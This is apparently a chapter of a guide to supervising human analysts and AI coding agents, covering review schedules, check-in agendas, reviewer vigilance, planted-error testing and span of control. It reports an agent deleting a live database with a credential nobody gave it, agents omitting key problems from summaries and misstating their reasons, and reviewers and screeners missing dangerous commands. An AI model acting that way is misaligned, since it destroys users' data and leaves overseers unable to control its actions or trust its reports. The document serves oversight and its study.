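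While waiting for an answer from any of these checks, the agent should either stop or continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent keeps working while a question is pending, a rejection may arrive after the damage is done.

### The PocketOS database deletion

No practical schedule of timed checks would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use. To get around a credential problem, the agent deleted a volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Even someone watching couldn't have stopped it partway, because the agent deleted the volume with a single command.

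A check triggered by an event could have helped when the credential failed and the agent left its assigned task to try its own fix, or just before the deletion. The founder, Jer Crane, said the project's settings already contained explicit safety rules, but these were instructions to the agent and didn't block the command.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the incident from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the database. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. This delay did not protect the database, because the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes at once. The token the agent had found gave it access to everything in the account, far more than its task required.

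Railway later recovered the data, but by then PocketOS's customers had lost reservations and Crane had begun rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface too. With that delay, even a daily check would be soon enough to undo a deletion, as long as the reviewer noticed it. Making an action reversible can therefore allow a timed check to handle a problem that would otherwise need an event-triggered one.

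### A sample schedule for an eight-hour task

Suppose the shop gives its agent eight hours to forecast sales for all its regions and draw up the purchase orders. The agent has a 40-hour time horizon and works five times as fast as a person, so it makes about 0.087 fatal errors per clock hour. If a review costs $30 and an undiscovered error wastes $200 of work per clock hour, the square-root rule gives an interval of about 1.9 hours, or about four timed checks during the task.

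Luo and Ding suggest fixing the last review at the end of the task and spacing the others by the same method. With half-hour stages and both κ and η at 0.5, checking after 1, 2.5, 5 and 8 hours is one of several equally good schedules.

| When | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The agent presents its plan and any open questions | Answers are cheapest before any work depends on them |
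| After 1 hour | First timed check | An error in loading or converting the data would spoil everything later |
| After 2.5 hours | Second timed check | The first regional forecasts are ready, and the others will use the same method |
| After 5 hours | Third timed check | The agent is about to turn the forecasts into orders |
| After 8 hours | Final check, before any order goes out | Mistakes are still reversible |
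| Before it sends, pays or deletes anything, or uses a credential that nobody gave it | The agent stops until a person approves | The action may be impossible to undo |
| When it changes its plan or has a question | The agent continues only with unaffected work | A late answer then can't come after the damage |

The times exclude any period the agent spends waiting for a person. It makes sense to move a timed check by a few minutes to the end of a step, when there is a finished result to look at. No experiment has tested this schedule, so the shop should treat it as a first version.

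If a check finds a serious error, the next one should come within an hour of the correction, since the redone work can fail too. A reviewer who is uneasy but can't find anything wrong can also schedule the next check early. For example, the reviewing model in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* can let the agent continue but mark the case as urgent, which brings the next review forward.

After several clean runs of the same kind of task, the shop can drop to three timed checks, which the same calculation places after 2, 4.5 and 8 hours. The approvals for sending, paying and deleting should stay, because a disastrous action would do just as much harm even though a more reliable agent is less likely to take one.

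## What to examine and what to say at a check-in

On Monday morning, the supervisor might have found the problem with the headphone prices by looking at the price table. Asking the analyst how the forecast was going would not have uncovered it, because the analyst thought it was going well.

### Looking at the work and asking about it

A supervisor can look at the work directly, ask the worker about it, or ask someone else. The psychologist Judith Komaki studied what managers do in workplaces ranging from insurance offices to racing sailboats. Monitoring people's work and letting them know what the manager thought of it seemed to distinguish effective managers from ineffective ones. Komaki calls the second behavior "communicating consequences", and it includes neutral remarks that only show the manager has noticed.

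*The Role of Performance Directives in Predicting Supervisory Effectiveness* (Minnich, 2007) reviews these studies. In the first, from 1986, observers followed 24 insurance managers and recorded what they said and did. Managers whose superiors rated them as effective motivators spent 2.9% of their time monitoring, or about 70 minutes of a 40-hour week, compared with 2.0%, or 48 minutes, for the others. The two groups differed in their use of only one monitoring method, work sampling, which means examining the work or watching people do it. The managers rated effective spent 0.46% of their time on it, or about 11 minutes a week, compared with 0.09%, or about two minutes, for the others.

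The finding is attractive to a busy manager because eleven minutes is very little time. But Minnich warns that comparing small groups from the two ends of a scale may exaggerate differences. The ratings also came from the managers' own bosses, who may have given higher ratings because they like managers who check on people.

Race results are harder to influence in this way. Komaki, Desselles and Bowman (1989), in *Definitely Not A Breeze*, studied skippers in a regatta. According to Minnich, among the 19 crews, skippers who monitored more finished higher in the series, with a correlation of about 0.5. In a later study of 28 practice races, crews whose skippers monitored more hoisted a sail faster but crossed the starting line later. Perhaps a skipper watching the crew has less attention left for the start.

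The evidence on work sampling is mixed. Brewer (1994), in *Supervisory Behavior and Team Performance Amongst Police Patrol Sergeants*, reports on 20 sergeants observed over several months. Sergeants of better teams monitored more, but by asking officers to report on their own work, and work sampling made no difference. This may be because sergeants can't easily watch officers who are out on patrol. Jensen, in *Effective Supervisory Behavior*, expected newspaper managers whose superiors rated them well to spend more time checking on people. Data from 34 managers did not support this, which Jensen attributed to significant problems with the method and a questionable theory.

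Experiments give better evidence that monitoring changes how people work, though it doesn't always improve their work. Minnich describes one by Larson and Callahan, in which 90 students spent two hours proofreading and alphabetizing. When an experimenter came in about every 20 minutes to collect and examine their work on one of the two tasks, students did more of that task, and more still if the experimenter told them how they were doing. Brewer and Ridgway repeated the experiment and also measured the effect on the other task. Students did more of the task they thought the experimenter was checking, but in some conditions they did it less accurately, and they did less of the other task and did it worse.

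A supervisor who always reviews the same report can expect that report to improve at the expense of everything else. It's better to choose a different piece of work each time, without announcing which one in advance, and to check whether it is right before measuring how much was done.

Feedback also seems to be more effective when the supervisor has looked at the work. In another experiment that Minnich reviews, 73 students sorted mail. Those who got feedback from a supervisor who had monitored them scored 94.2%, compared with 82.8% for those who got feedback without being monitored. The monitored students also spoke better of the supervisor afterwards.

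### Keeping feedback on the task

Feedback can do harm even when the supervisor has examined the work carefully. In *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi summarize their 1996 meta-analysis of 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't, with 23,663 observations in total. On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person who gets feedback ahead of about 66% of those who don't. But feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons. On average, it made no difference whether the feedback was about success or failure.

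In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, people compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap. They can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones. Feedback that draws attention to the task leads them to work on it, while feedback that draws attention to themselves makes them worry about how they look. That worry takes up attention the task needs and stirs up feelings that get in the way.

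If the manager tells the analyst, "The electronics prices are in cents, so this total is too high," the analyst will think about prices. If the manager says, "I expected better from someone with your experience," the analyst will probably think about the manager's opinion of them. Praise such as "You're the best analyst we have" may do the same. In the meta-analysis, feedback that included praise or destructive criticism had weaker effects than feedback without them.

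Feedback also worked better on simple or familiar tasks, so, as Kluger and DeNisi point out, the people who probably need feedback most benefit least from the usual kind. Their main advice is to tie feedback to a goal the person already has, because this keeps attention on the task. They also found that employees who want more feedback than they get often lack clear goals, so a manager who is asked for more feedback should first check whether the person knows what good work would look like.

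They call the theory an initial explanation and admit they can't say why feedback works differently for, say, tennis and management. The comparison between kinds of feedback is also indirect, since studies that used praise may have differed from the others in many ways.

Telling people how they rank against their colleagues is one kind of feedback that invites them to think about themselves, and more recent field studies have found similarly mixed effects for it. *Talking about Performance or Paying for it?* (Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, 2021) lists studies in which it raised performance, studies in which it lowered performance, and one in which it had no effect. These results fit the theory, but they also fit many other explanations.

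### Regular conversations in 224 supermarkets

Manthei and colleagues also ran an unusually good test of check-ins themselves, in one region of a German discount supermarket chain. The company had mostly judged store managers on sales and wanted them to think about profit. All 224 managers received online training on a new profit measure and a guide to which products had the highest margins. The researchers then randomly assigned whole districts to one of four groups for April to June 2017.

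In two of the groups, the store manager's supervisor was supposed to talk with the manager about profit every two weeks. The supervisor asked what the manager had done to raise profits, what problems had come up, and what the manager planned to do before the next meeting, then wrote brief notes. Supervisors held an average of 3.5 of the six planned conversations, or about one every three to four weeks. Managers in two groups, one of which also had the conversations, could earn a bonus of 5 cents for every euro of profit above 80% of the planned amount. The bonus averaged €535 over the three months.

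| Group | Stores | Monthly profit per store, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Training only (control) | 60 | – |
| Conversations | 50 | €1,370 higher |
| Bonus | 51 | No significant difference |
| Conversations and bonus | 63 | No significant difference |

The conversations alone raised profits by about 7%, and each took at most €40 worth of the two managers' time. The size of the gain is uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 2% to 16% in one version of the analysis. Adding the bonus eliminated the gain. The researchers had expected the conversations and the bonus to each add less when combined, but they had not expected the combination to do worse than the conversations alone.

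The supervisors' notes suggest why. Store managers with and without a bonus reported about the same number of activities and plans, but managers without a bonus mentioned an average of 0.75 problems per conversation, compared with 0.27 for those with one. In the bonus group, 60% never mentioned a problem in any meeting, compared with 22% of the others. Manthei and colleagues argue that managers who earn a bonus on profit may fear that asking for help will look selfish, and so try to handle problems alone.

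Among stores where a problem came up, those with both conversations and a bonus did almost as well as those with conversations alone. This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because managers who bring up problems may differ in other ways from those who don't.

The gain was largest in the first two months and disappeared once the conversations stopped, so the store managers don't seem to have learned anything lasting. More likely, they kept working on profit because they knew they would soon have to explain what they had done. The experiment was too short to show whether the gain would have lasted through a year of such meetings.

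The researchers had also registered a second region for the experiment but left it out of the analysis. Senior managers there didn't support the project, supervisors held only 2.4 conversations per store, and bonus payments were late. The 7% therefore comes from a region where management supported the idea, though leaving out the second region doesn't bias the comparison within the first.

These conversations relied on what store managers said about their own work, but this doesn't count against work sampling, because the supervisors already visited each store about twice a week and could see whether the shelves were full. In the conversations, they learned about problems, which are hard to see from outside and which people mention only if it seems safe. This is another reason to keep pay out of check-ins.

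### Why an agent's own summary is weak evidence

Asking a person is often the only way to find out what they tried and where they got stuck. An agent's trace already contains most of this, so the agent's summary adds less. The summary can also be wrong for the same reason as the work. If the shop's agent has mistakenly assumed that all the prices are in dollars, its report will describe the price data as clean.

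The summary may also leave out the most important thing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* includes five research tasks based on real problems with autonomous agents. In one, some test data had leaked into a model's training data, so the model's score appeared to improve. In another, the checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because the software reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. OpenAI's coding agent Codex disclosed the key issue in none of the five tasks when it worked normally, and in all five when the researchers added the self-review procedure described earlier. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the procedure, so the results don't show how often agents leave such things out.

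An agent's explanation of its reasons isn't much safer to rely on. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, including 12 at one large technology company. One said that about 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and that it sounded just as confident as when it was right.

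### What to read instead

The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when most of the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. They rarely watched an agent work and mostly reviewed the result, using shortcuts. Each shortcut relies too heavily on something that is worth reading.

Many of the developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. A plan is a good place to start because it is short and the reviewer may have helped write it, but the agent can depart from it. The reviewer should look for where the work differs from the plan. A change of approach is often sensible, but it may need a new test or someone's approval. In another of the five research tasks, a program switched to a different method after a failure, and the switch changed how it generated random numbers for each problem.

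The changed files show what the agent did. One developer, P17, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on P17 to know how the code worked, while others skimmed. A reviewer without time to read everything can first list the changed files and check whether the task gave the agent any reason to touch them. The files worth reading in full are those that much of the later work depends on, such as the one that loads the shop's prices. For work other than code, the reviewer can examine whatever the agent created, edited, sent or deleted.

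Tests can miss a lot, but developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was right. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, researchers made 500 changes to software across 100 tasks. Each change altered something the documentation described, yet the existing tests still passed. One change relaxed a rule so that answers only had to be similar in meaning instead of matching exactly, so the same score no longer meant the same thing. A reviewer should find out what the tests cover and whether the agent wrote or edited them. Adding one case with a known answer also helps. A test that the headphones cost $40 would have caught the shop's error in the first hour.

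Unresolved choices are decisions that the request left open and the agent made alone. For example, the shop never said whether the forecast should include discontinued products. Either answer may be reasonable, but the manager should know which one the agent chose. The reviewer can usefully ask which of the agent's assumptions would change the orders if they were wrong.

Contradictions in the trace are the hardest to find, because the conflicting entries may be hundreds of steps apart. The reviewer can search for errors, warnings, repeated attempts and words such as "assume", "simulated" or "skip", then compare the totals at different stages. In the shop's trace, a pair of headphones might appear at $4,000 a few steps from a web page that lists it at $40.

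Another AI model can help with the search, but it will miss a lot. In the 500 altered programs, the best of eight models scored 0.51 out of 1 for locating the changes when it read the software directly. A tool that grouped the evidence by what the software does raised the best score to 0.61. The researchers also gave models the records of 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. On average, three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest records and 42% of the longest. For a long run, it is therefore safer to give the reviewing model one stretch of the trace and a specific question than to give it the whole trace and ask it to find anything wrong.

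Some developers felt more confident when two different agents agreed. This is a weak check, given how often different models make the same mistake.

### Correcting an agent

When a manager corrects the analyst's forecast, the analyst usually also stops believing that the headphones cost $4,000. With an agent, the reviewer has to correct the work, the belief and the instructions separately.

The first job is to repair the work, including everything that depended on the error. In the shop, that means fixing the line that loads the prices, then the forecast, the report and any draft orders. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts too. Comparing the files before and after the fix makes this review quicker.

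Next, the reviewer has to remove the false belief, which may still be in the conversation, the agent's own notes, a summary of earlier steps or messages to other agents. Telling the agent that it is wrong doesn't remove the belief from any of these places, and false beliefs often persisted after warnings in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced. One of the developers, P02, had found that an agent given the right information partway through a task didn't recover, so P02 would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Newer agents may recover better. For a serious error, though, the most reliable method is still to restore the agent to a point before the mistake, or start a new session, with the correct fact in the request. The reviewer should also search the saved notes for the old claim and delete or correct it wherever it appears.

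If the same error could come up in another task, the reviewer should also change the standing instructions, the file that the agent reads at the start of every job. One developer called this file their most important asset and constantly improved it. The reviewer should state in each entry when it applies, as in "In the orders database, electronics prices are in cents. All other prices are in dollars." A vaguer entry, such as "be careful with prices", gives the agent nothing to check. An error caused by a one-off typo in the request doesn't need an entry, and a file full of such entries becomes hard to maintain.

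Finally, the reviewer should rerun the case that failed, along with one that was already right.

### An agenda for a check-in with a person

This takes about 20 minutes. The questions in steps 2, 3 and 5 follow the ones in the supermarket experiment.

1. Before the conversation, choose a recent piece of work and check part of it against the original source.
2. Ask what the person has done toward the current goal since the last check-in.
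3. Ask what problems have come up, and offer help with at least one. If the answer is "none" several times in a row, ask about a part of the work that is usually difficult.
4. Discuss the piece you checked. Describe what you found, what the goal requires and how the two differ, and leave out remarks about the person.
5. Agree on what the person will do before the next check-in, and write it down in a line or two.

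### An agenda for reviewing an agent

The reviewer reads the agent's summary near the end, so that it doesn't influence where they look.

1. Reread the original request, then the plan. Mark any choice that the request left open.
2. List what the agent changed, sent or deleted, and look into anything the task didn't call for.
3. Open one important result and trace it back to its source.
4. Check what the tests cover, and run one case with a known answer.
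5. Search the trace for warnings, failed steps, changes of plan and figures that disagree.
6. Read the summary and note anything important that it omits or gets wrong.
7. Decide whether the agent should continue, continue with a correction, or go back to an earlier state. If there was an error, correct the work, the notes and, where needed, the standing instructions before the agent resumes.

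## Keeping reviewers attentive

A reviewer can follow every step of an agenda and still miss an error on the screen. Attention fades during a long session, and people overlook rare errors more often than common ones. A reliable agent's errors are therefore harder to catch, because its reviewer reads long stretches of correct work between them.

### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was asked to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. People in Mackworth's experiments watched for brief, occasional signals and detected fewer of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay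 close attention did not.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss signals. People may get worse at telling signals from the background, want stronger evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate think several of these causes usually operate at once. A break should help a reviewer who has stopped looking, but one who has become reluctant to report doubtful cases may need permission to raise them.

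Traces stay on the screen, unlike radar signals. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that people who read mammograms mostly improved as a session went on. They could look at each image for as long as they needed, and may have cared more about the result than laboratory volunteers do. Mackworth's half hour is therefore a better guide for someone watching an agent live than for someone reading finished work at their own pace.

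### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff found a similar pattern in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with misses rising from 10% to 31% as targets became rarer. But people who could take back their previous answer missed only 10% of the rarest targets. Many misses were hasty answers from people who had got used to saying no. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that letting people correct their answers has not removed the effect in harder searches.

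Experts miss rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases they read then showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but if anything the radiologists had more reason to be careful in their normal work, where they thought all the cases were real patients.

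A more reliable agent is still worth having, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose 1% of reviews involve an error instead of 50%, and the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 7% to 30%, as in the 2005 experiment. The share of reviews in which an error gets through then falls from 3.5% to 0.3%. That is about a 12-fold improvement, rather than 50-fold, because reviewers miss more of the errors that remain.

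### Approval prompts and plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a test of how closely people read approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways.

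In everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans. Neither figure measures how well people catch problems, because most single actions are safe and people may reject a sound plan when they want something different.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check by default. The testers were also working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose by approving. The 13.6% is good evidence that people click through prompts, but an engineer protecting a live database may well do better.

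Other evidence suggests that people scrutinize agents less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer line-specific comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' changes were not getting smaller, but approval rates don't measure how many faults got through. Approving more can also be part of a different way of supervising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data in which experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval, but also interrupted the agent more.

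### Confident reviewers who miss errors

A reviewer's confidence is not a reliable sign that the work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

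In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did something beyond running the required tests, but often it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and wouldn't be. Reviewers produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

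A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a failed test, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second group had only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, so this result is tentative.

Before opening the work, a reviewer can list the mistakes that would matter, to guard against false confidence. The review is finished when they have tested for each one, even if they felt sure earlier.

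### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions and give them more to judge each time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second system's routine requests use up attention the reviewer needs for a dangerous one, even though sending more actions may seem safer. This argument rests on modeling, not on a study of reviewers.

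An operator can avoid many permission prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox works only if someone has set its limits correctly.

Reviewers can also approve a plan instead of each step. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, though a test with deliberately faulty plans would be better evidence. Actions that are hard to undo still need their own approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that these approval prompts should show whether the user could reverse the action.

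### Automated screening

A program or a second AI model can check everything and pass only the exceptions to reviewers. In Anthropic's test, an automated screener blocked 89% of dangerous commands (937 of 1,053) and did equally well late in a session. Screening may also help with traces. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that in most of them an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have found the error, though they didn't test such a checker.

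Screening makes errors more common among the actions a person reviews. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and a screener flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. The reviewer sees about 29 actions, nine of them dangerous, so nearly one in three is dangerous, compared with one in a hundred without screening.

Critics can fairly object that this only moves the problem, since the tenth dangerous action is now among some 970 that nobody reads. Having a person approve the same commands after the screener would hardly help. In Anthropic's test, testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the screener missed. They would have refused about 16 if people and the screener had missed commands independently. It is more useful to have someone examine a random sample of what the screener let through, which also shows how often the screener fails. Anthropic still recommends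 that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People who rarely review may also lose the skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Skill matters for this work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people.

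Reviewers therefore need regular practice without the screener. Once a week, they could do a full review before seeing what the screener flagged, and they could occasionally do the task by hand. No experiment has established how much practice is enough, but if the screener saves many hours of reading, reviewers have time for some practice.

### Planted errors

Airports routinely test their baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). As a result, screeners see threats more often, learn how well they are doing, and leave a record of what they found.

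Planting known errors can help reviewers detect real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with known targets and told them afterwards where the target was. Later experiments suggested that the benefit depends on how closely the planted targets resemble the real ones, so planting wrong prices may do little to help a reviewer notice a missing refund.

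Chen and Howe got less encouraging results when they compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many planted targets. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms, and they were no better at telling the two apart. Planting can still be worthwhile in the shop, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error can result in the wrong goods being sent out. But the best reason to plant errors is to measure how many the reviewer finds.

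### Breaks, limits and rotation

The evidence doesn't support any particular limit on reviews per hour. According to *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, research on how long to work without a break often appears contradictory. In Anthropic's test, people refused few dangerous commands even early in a session, so a limit alone would have achieved little.

For live monitoring, a break every half hour is a sensible start, given Mackworth's results. When reviewers read at their own pace, the supervisor can limit the time between breaks to the point where they start to catch fewer planted errors. This limit also affects how many agents one person can supervise.

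Rotation gives reviewers a rest from the same kind of work, but a new reviewer has to learn the task first. The evidence for rotation is mostly indirect and comes from experiments on breaks. Having two people review the same work may add little. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets.

### Estimating detection probability from planted errors

A supervisor can measure detection in a few weeks:

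1. Collect real errors from past work and make similar ones. In the shop, these might be a price in the wrong unit, a missing region and a duplicated order.
2. Tell reviewers that some work will contain planted errors, but not when or where.
3. Put each error into a copy of the work, at most one in every 20 or so reviews if there are enough reviews. Frequent planting makes errors seem common and the result too flattering.
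4. Record whether the reviewer finds it, then reveal it and return to the original.

If the reviewer finds k of n planted errors, the estimated detection probability is k/n. For a rough 95% interval, add two imaginary finds and two imaginary misses:

q = (k + 2)/(n + 4), and the interval is q ± 2√(q(1 − q)/(n + 4)).

With 14 of 20 found, the estimate is 70%. For the interval, q is 16/24, or 67%, and the margin is 19 percentage points.

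| Planted | Found | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 39% to 90% |
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 47% to 86% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

The third row matches the result for the radiologists, who found 35 of 50 cancers in their normal work. A perfect score on a small sample is weak evidence, because a reviewer who finds all ten planted errors could still have a true detection rate as low as about 67%.

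Twenty planted errors are enough to set a first schedule. In the earlier example with a $30 review, the best interval between reviews is 3.0 hours if reviewers detect 47% of errors and 4.8 hours if they detect 86%. Testing whether attention fades takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of confirming that detection drops from 70% to 50% between the first and third hours of a shift, a supervisor would need about 90 planted errors in each of those hours. A small team can pool its results over several months or schedule the most important reviews early in the shift.

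The estimate covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. When someone finds a real error late, the supervisor should check whether an earlier review missed it, then plant similar errors in the next round.

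## How many workers or agents one reviewer can handle

A supervisor who can keep to a review schedule for one analyst may be unable to keep to it for twenty. The number of workers who answer to one supervisor is called the span of control, and managers have argued for at least a century about how large it should be.

### Graicunas's count of relationships

In 1933 V. A. Graicunas tried to explain why even a small team can overload a manager. The paper, which Gulick and Urwick reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (1937), counts the relationships a manager has to keep in mind. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with Dick in Harry's presence and Harry in Dick's, which makes four. What Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick bring the total to six. For n subordinates, the count is

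n(2^(n−1) + n − 1),

which is 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 24,708 for twelve. Graicunas concluded that, except in routine work, a manager should have at most five subordinates and probably only four.

The formula counts possible relationships, most of the 24,708 will never matter, and Graicunas didn't measure how much of a manager's time any of them takes. He concedes that the different kinds can't be weighed against each other, and gives a second way of counting that produces only 21 relationships for four subordinates and 41 for five. The limit of four rests on his assumption that a manager can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 that involve groups, which are exactly the numbers for a team of four.

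The exception for routine work has held up better than the limit. If subordinates' jobs don't affect one another, most of these relationships hardly matter, and the manager can handle more people. Graicunas's example is a British general in the First World War with six direct subordinates, three of whom led similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with each other.

### How wide spans have become

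Most managers have more than four subordinates. In the United States, the average rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, according to Gallup, and has grown by nearly half since 2013. But very large teams account for much of the recent rise. Allwork.Space's *Managers are being stretched thin as average team size jumps* (2026) notes that the median team still has only five or six people. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) cites Gallup's finding that 66% of managers have fewer than 10 people and 13% have 25 or more.

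Companies have also been removing managers. About 41% of employees told the consulting firm Korn Ferry that their company had cut layers of management in the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*).

### Fewer workers per supervisor at airlines

Some evidence suggests that narrower supervisory spans improve results. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001), Gittell studied airline departures at several sites and found that teams coordinated and performed better when their supervisors had fewer subordinates.

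In *Engaging Co-workers in Relational Leadership*, Gittell found that having more supervisors per worker predicted better quality, faster turnaround of aircraft and higher productivity. This was a surprise, because many people at the time thought that removing supervisors would free workers to organize themselves. American Airlines had cut supervisors until each had an average of 33.8 airport workers. Its supervisors had little time for coaching and mostly tracked delays and decided which group to blame. "We only have time to focus on the bad apples," one said. At Southwest Airlines, where each supervisor had 8.7 workers, supervisors tried to find out why a flight was late and how to avoid the delay next time.

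The two airlines differed in many other ways, and nobody assigned spans at random. Southwest's supervisors also loaded bags and filled in during breaks, so 8.7 overstates how much supervision each worker got. The study is decent evidence that cutting supervisors can backfire when people have to work closely together, but it doesn't show that nine is the right number.

Gittell also cites research that casts doubt on Graicunas's explanation. Supervisors of highly interdependent teams did not spend significantly more time coordinating, because the workers themselves coordinated more. Gittell suggests that a supervisor with a small team can build shared goals and help people interpret results that are hard to read from the work alone.

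### What lets a span widen

A time budget is more useful than a universal limit. In the earlier example, an analyst needs a 20-minute review every 5.5 hours. That is about seven reviews a week, which take 2.4 hours. A manager with 20 hours a week for reviewing could handle eight such analysts at most. Several things change that number:

- **Other duties.** If the manager has only 10 hours for reviewing, the limit falls to four analysts. A summary of Gallup's research in Animal Health Digest's *Rewriting the role of manager team size span of control* similarly warns that managers who do a lot of work of their own may struggle unless their team is small. This is a common problem. Lagonsin (2026), in *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure*, describes a survey of 521 business leaders by the software company Betterworks. More than 80% of them said that the manager's role had grown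 over three years, and 47% said that managers also had larger teams.
- **Experience.** If experienced analysts make a quarter as many errors, the best interval doubles, and the manager can handle about 16.
- **Similar tasks.** A manager who doesn't have to recall a different project each time can review faster. Cutting each review from 20 minutes to 15, at the same interval, raises the limit from eight analysts to eleven.
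- **Little interdependence.** When analysts work on separate regions, the manager can review each forecast alone. If they share one database, each review also has to cover how their changes fit together.

### Fan-out, the equivalent for machines

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can control. The basic formula, as Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give it, is

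fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to inspect its work and correct it. While one machine runs unattended, the person can handle several others. The 1 in the formula counts that first machine.

The 5.5-hour (330-minute) review interval can serve as an agent's neglect time. If each review takes 20 minutes of interaction, the fan-out is 330 ÷ 20 + 1 = 17.5, so one reviewer could handle about 17 agents, going from one review to the next without a pause.

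Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, use a slightly different formula:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time is how long a machine keeps making progress after an instruction. It is the neglect time plus any part of the interaction when the machine is still working. If the machine works throughout the interaction, the two formulas give the same answer. If an agent stops for its review, Olsen and Wood's formula gives 16.5 instead of 17.5, because it counts only the agents that are working.

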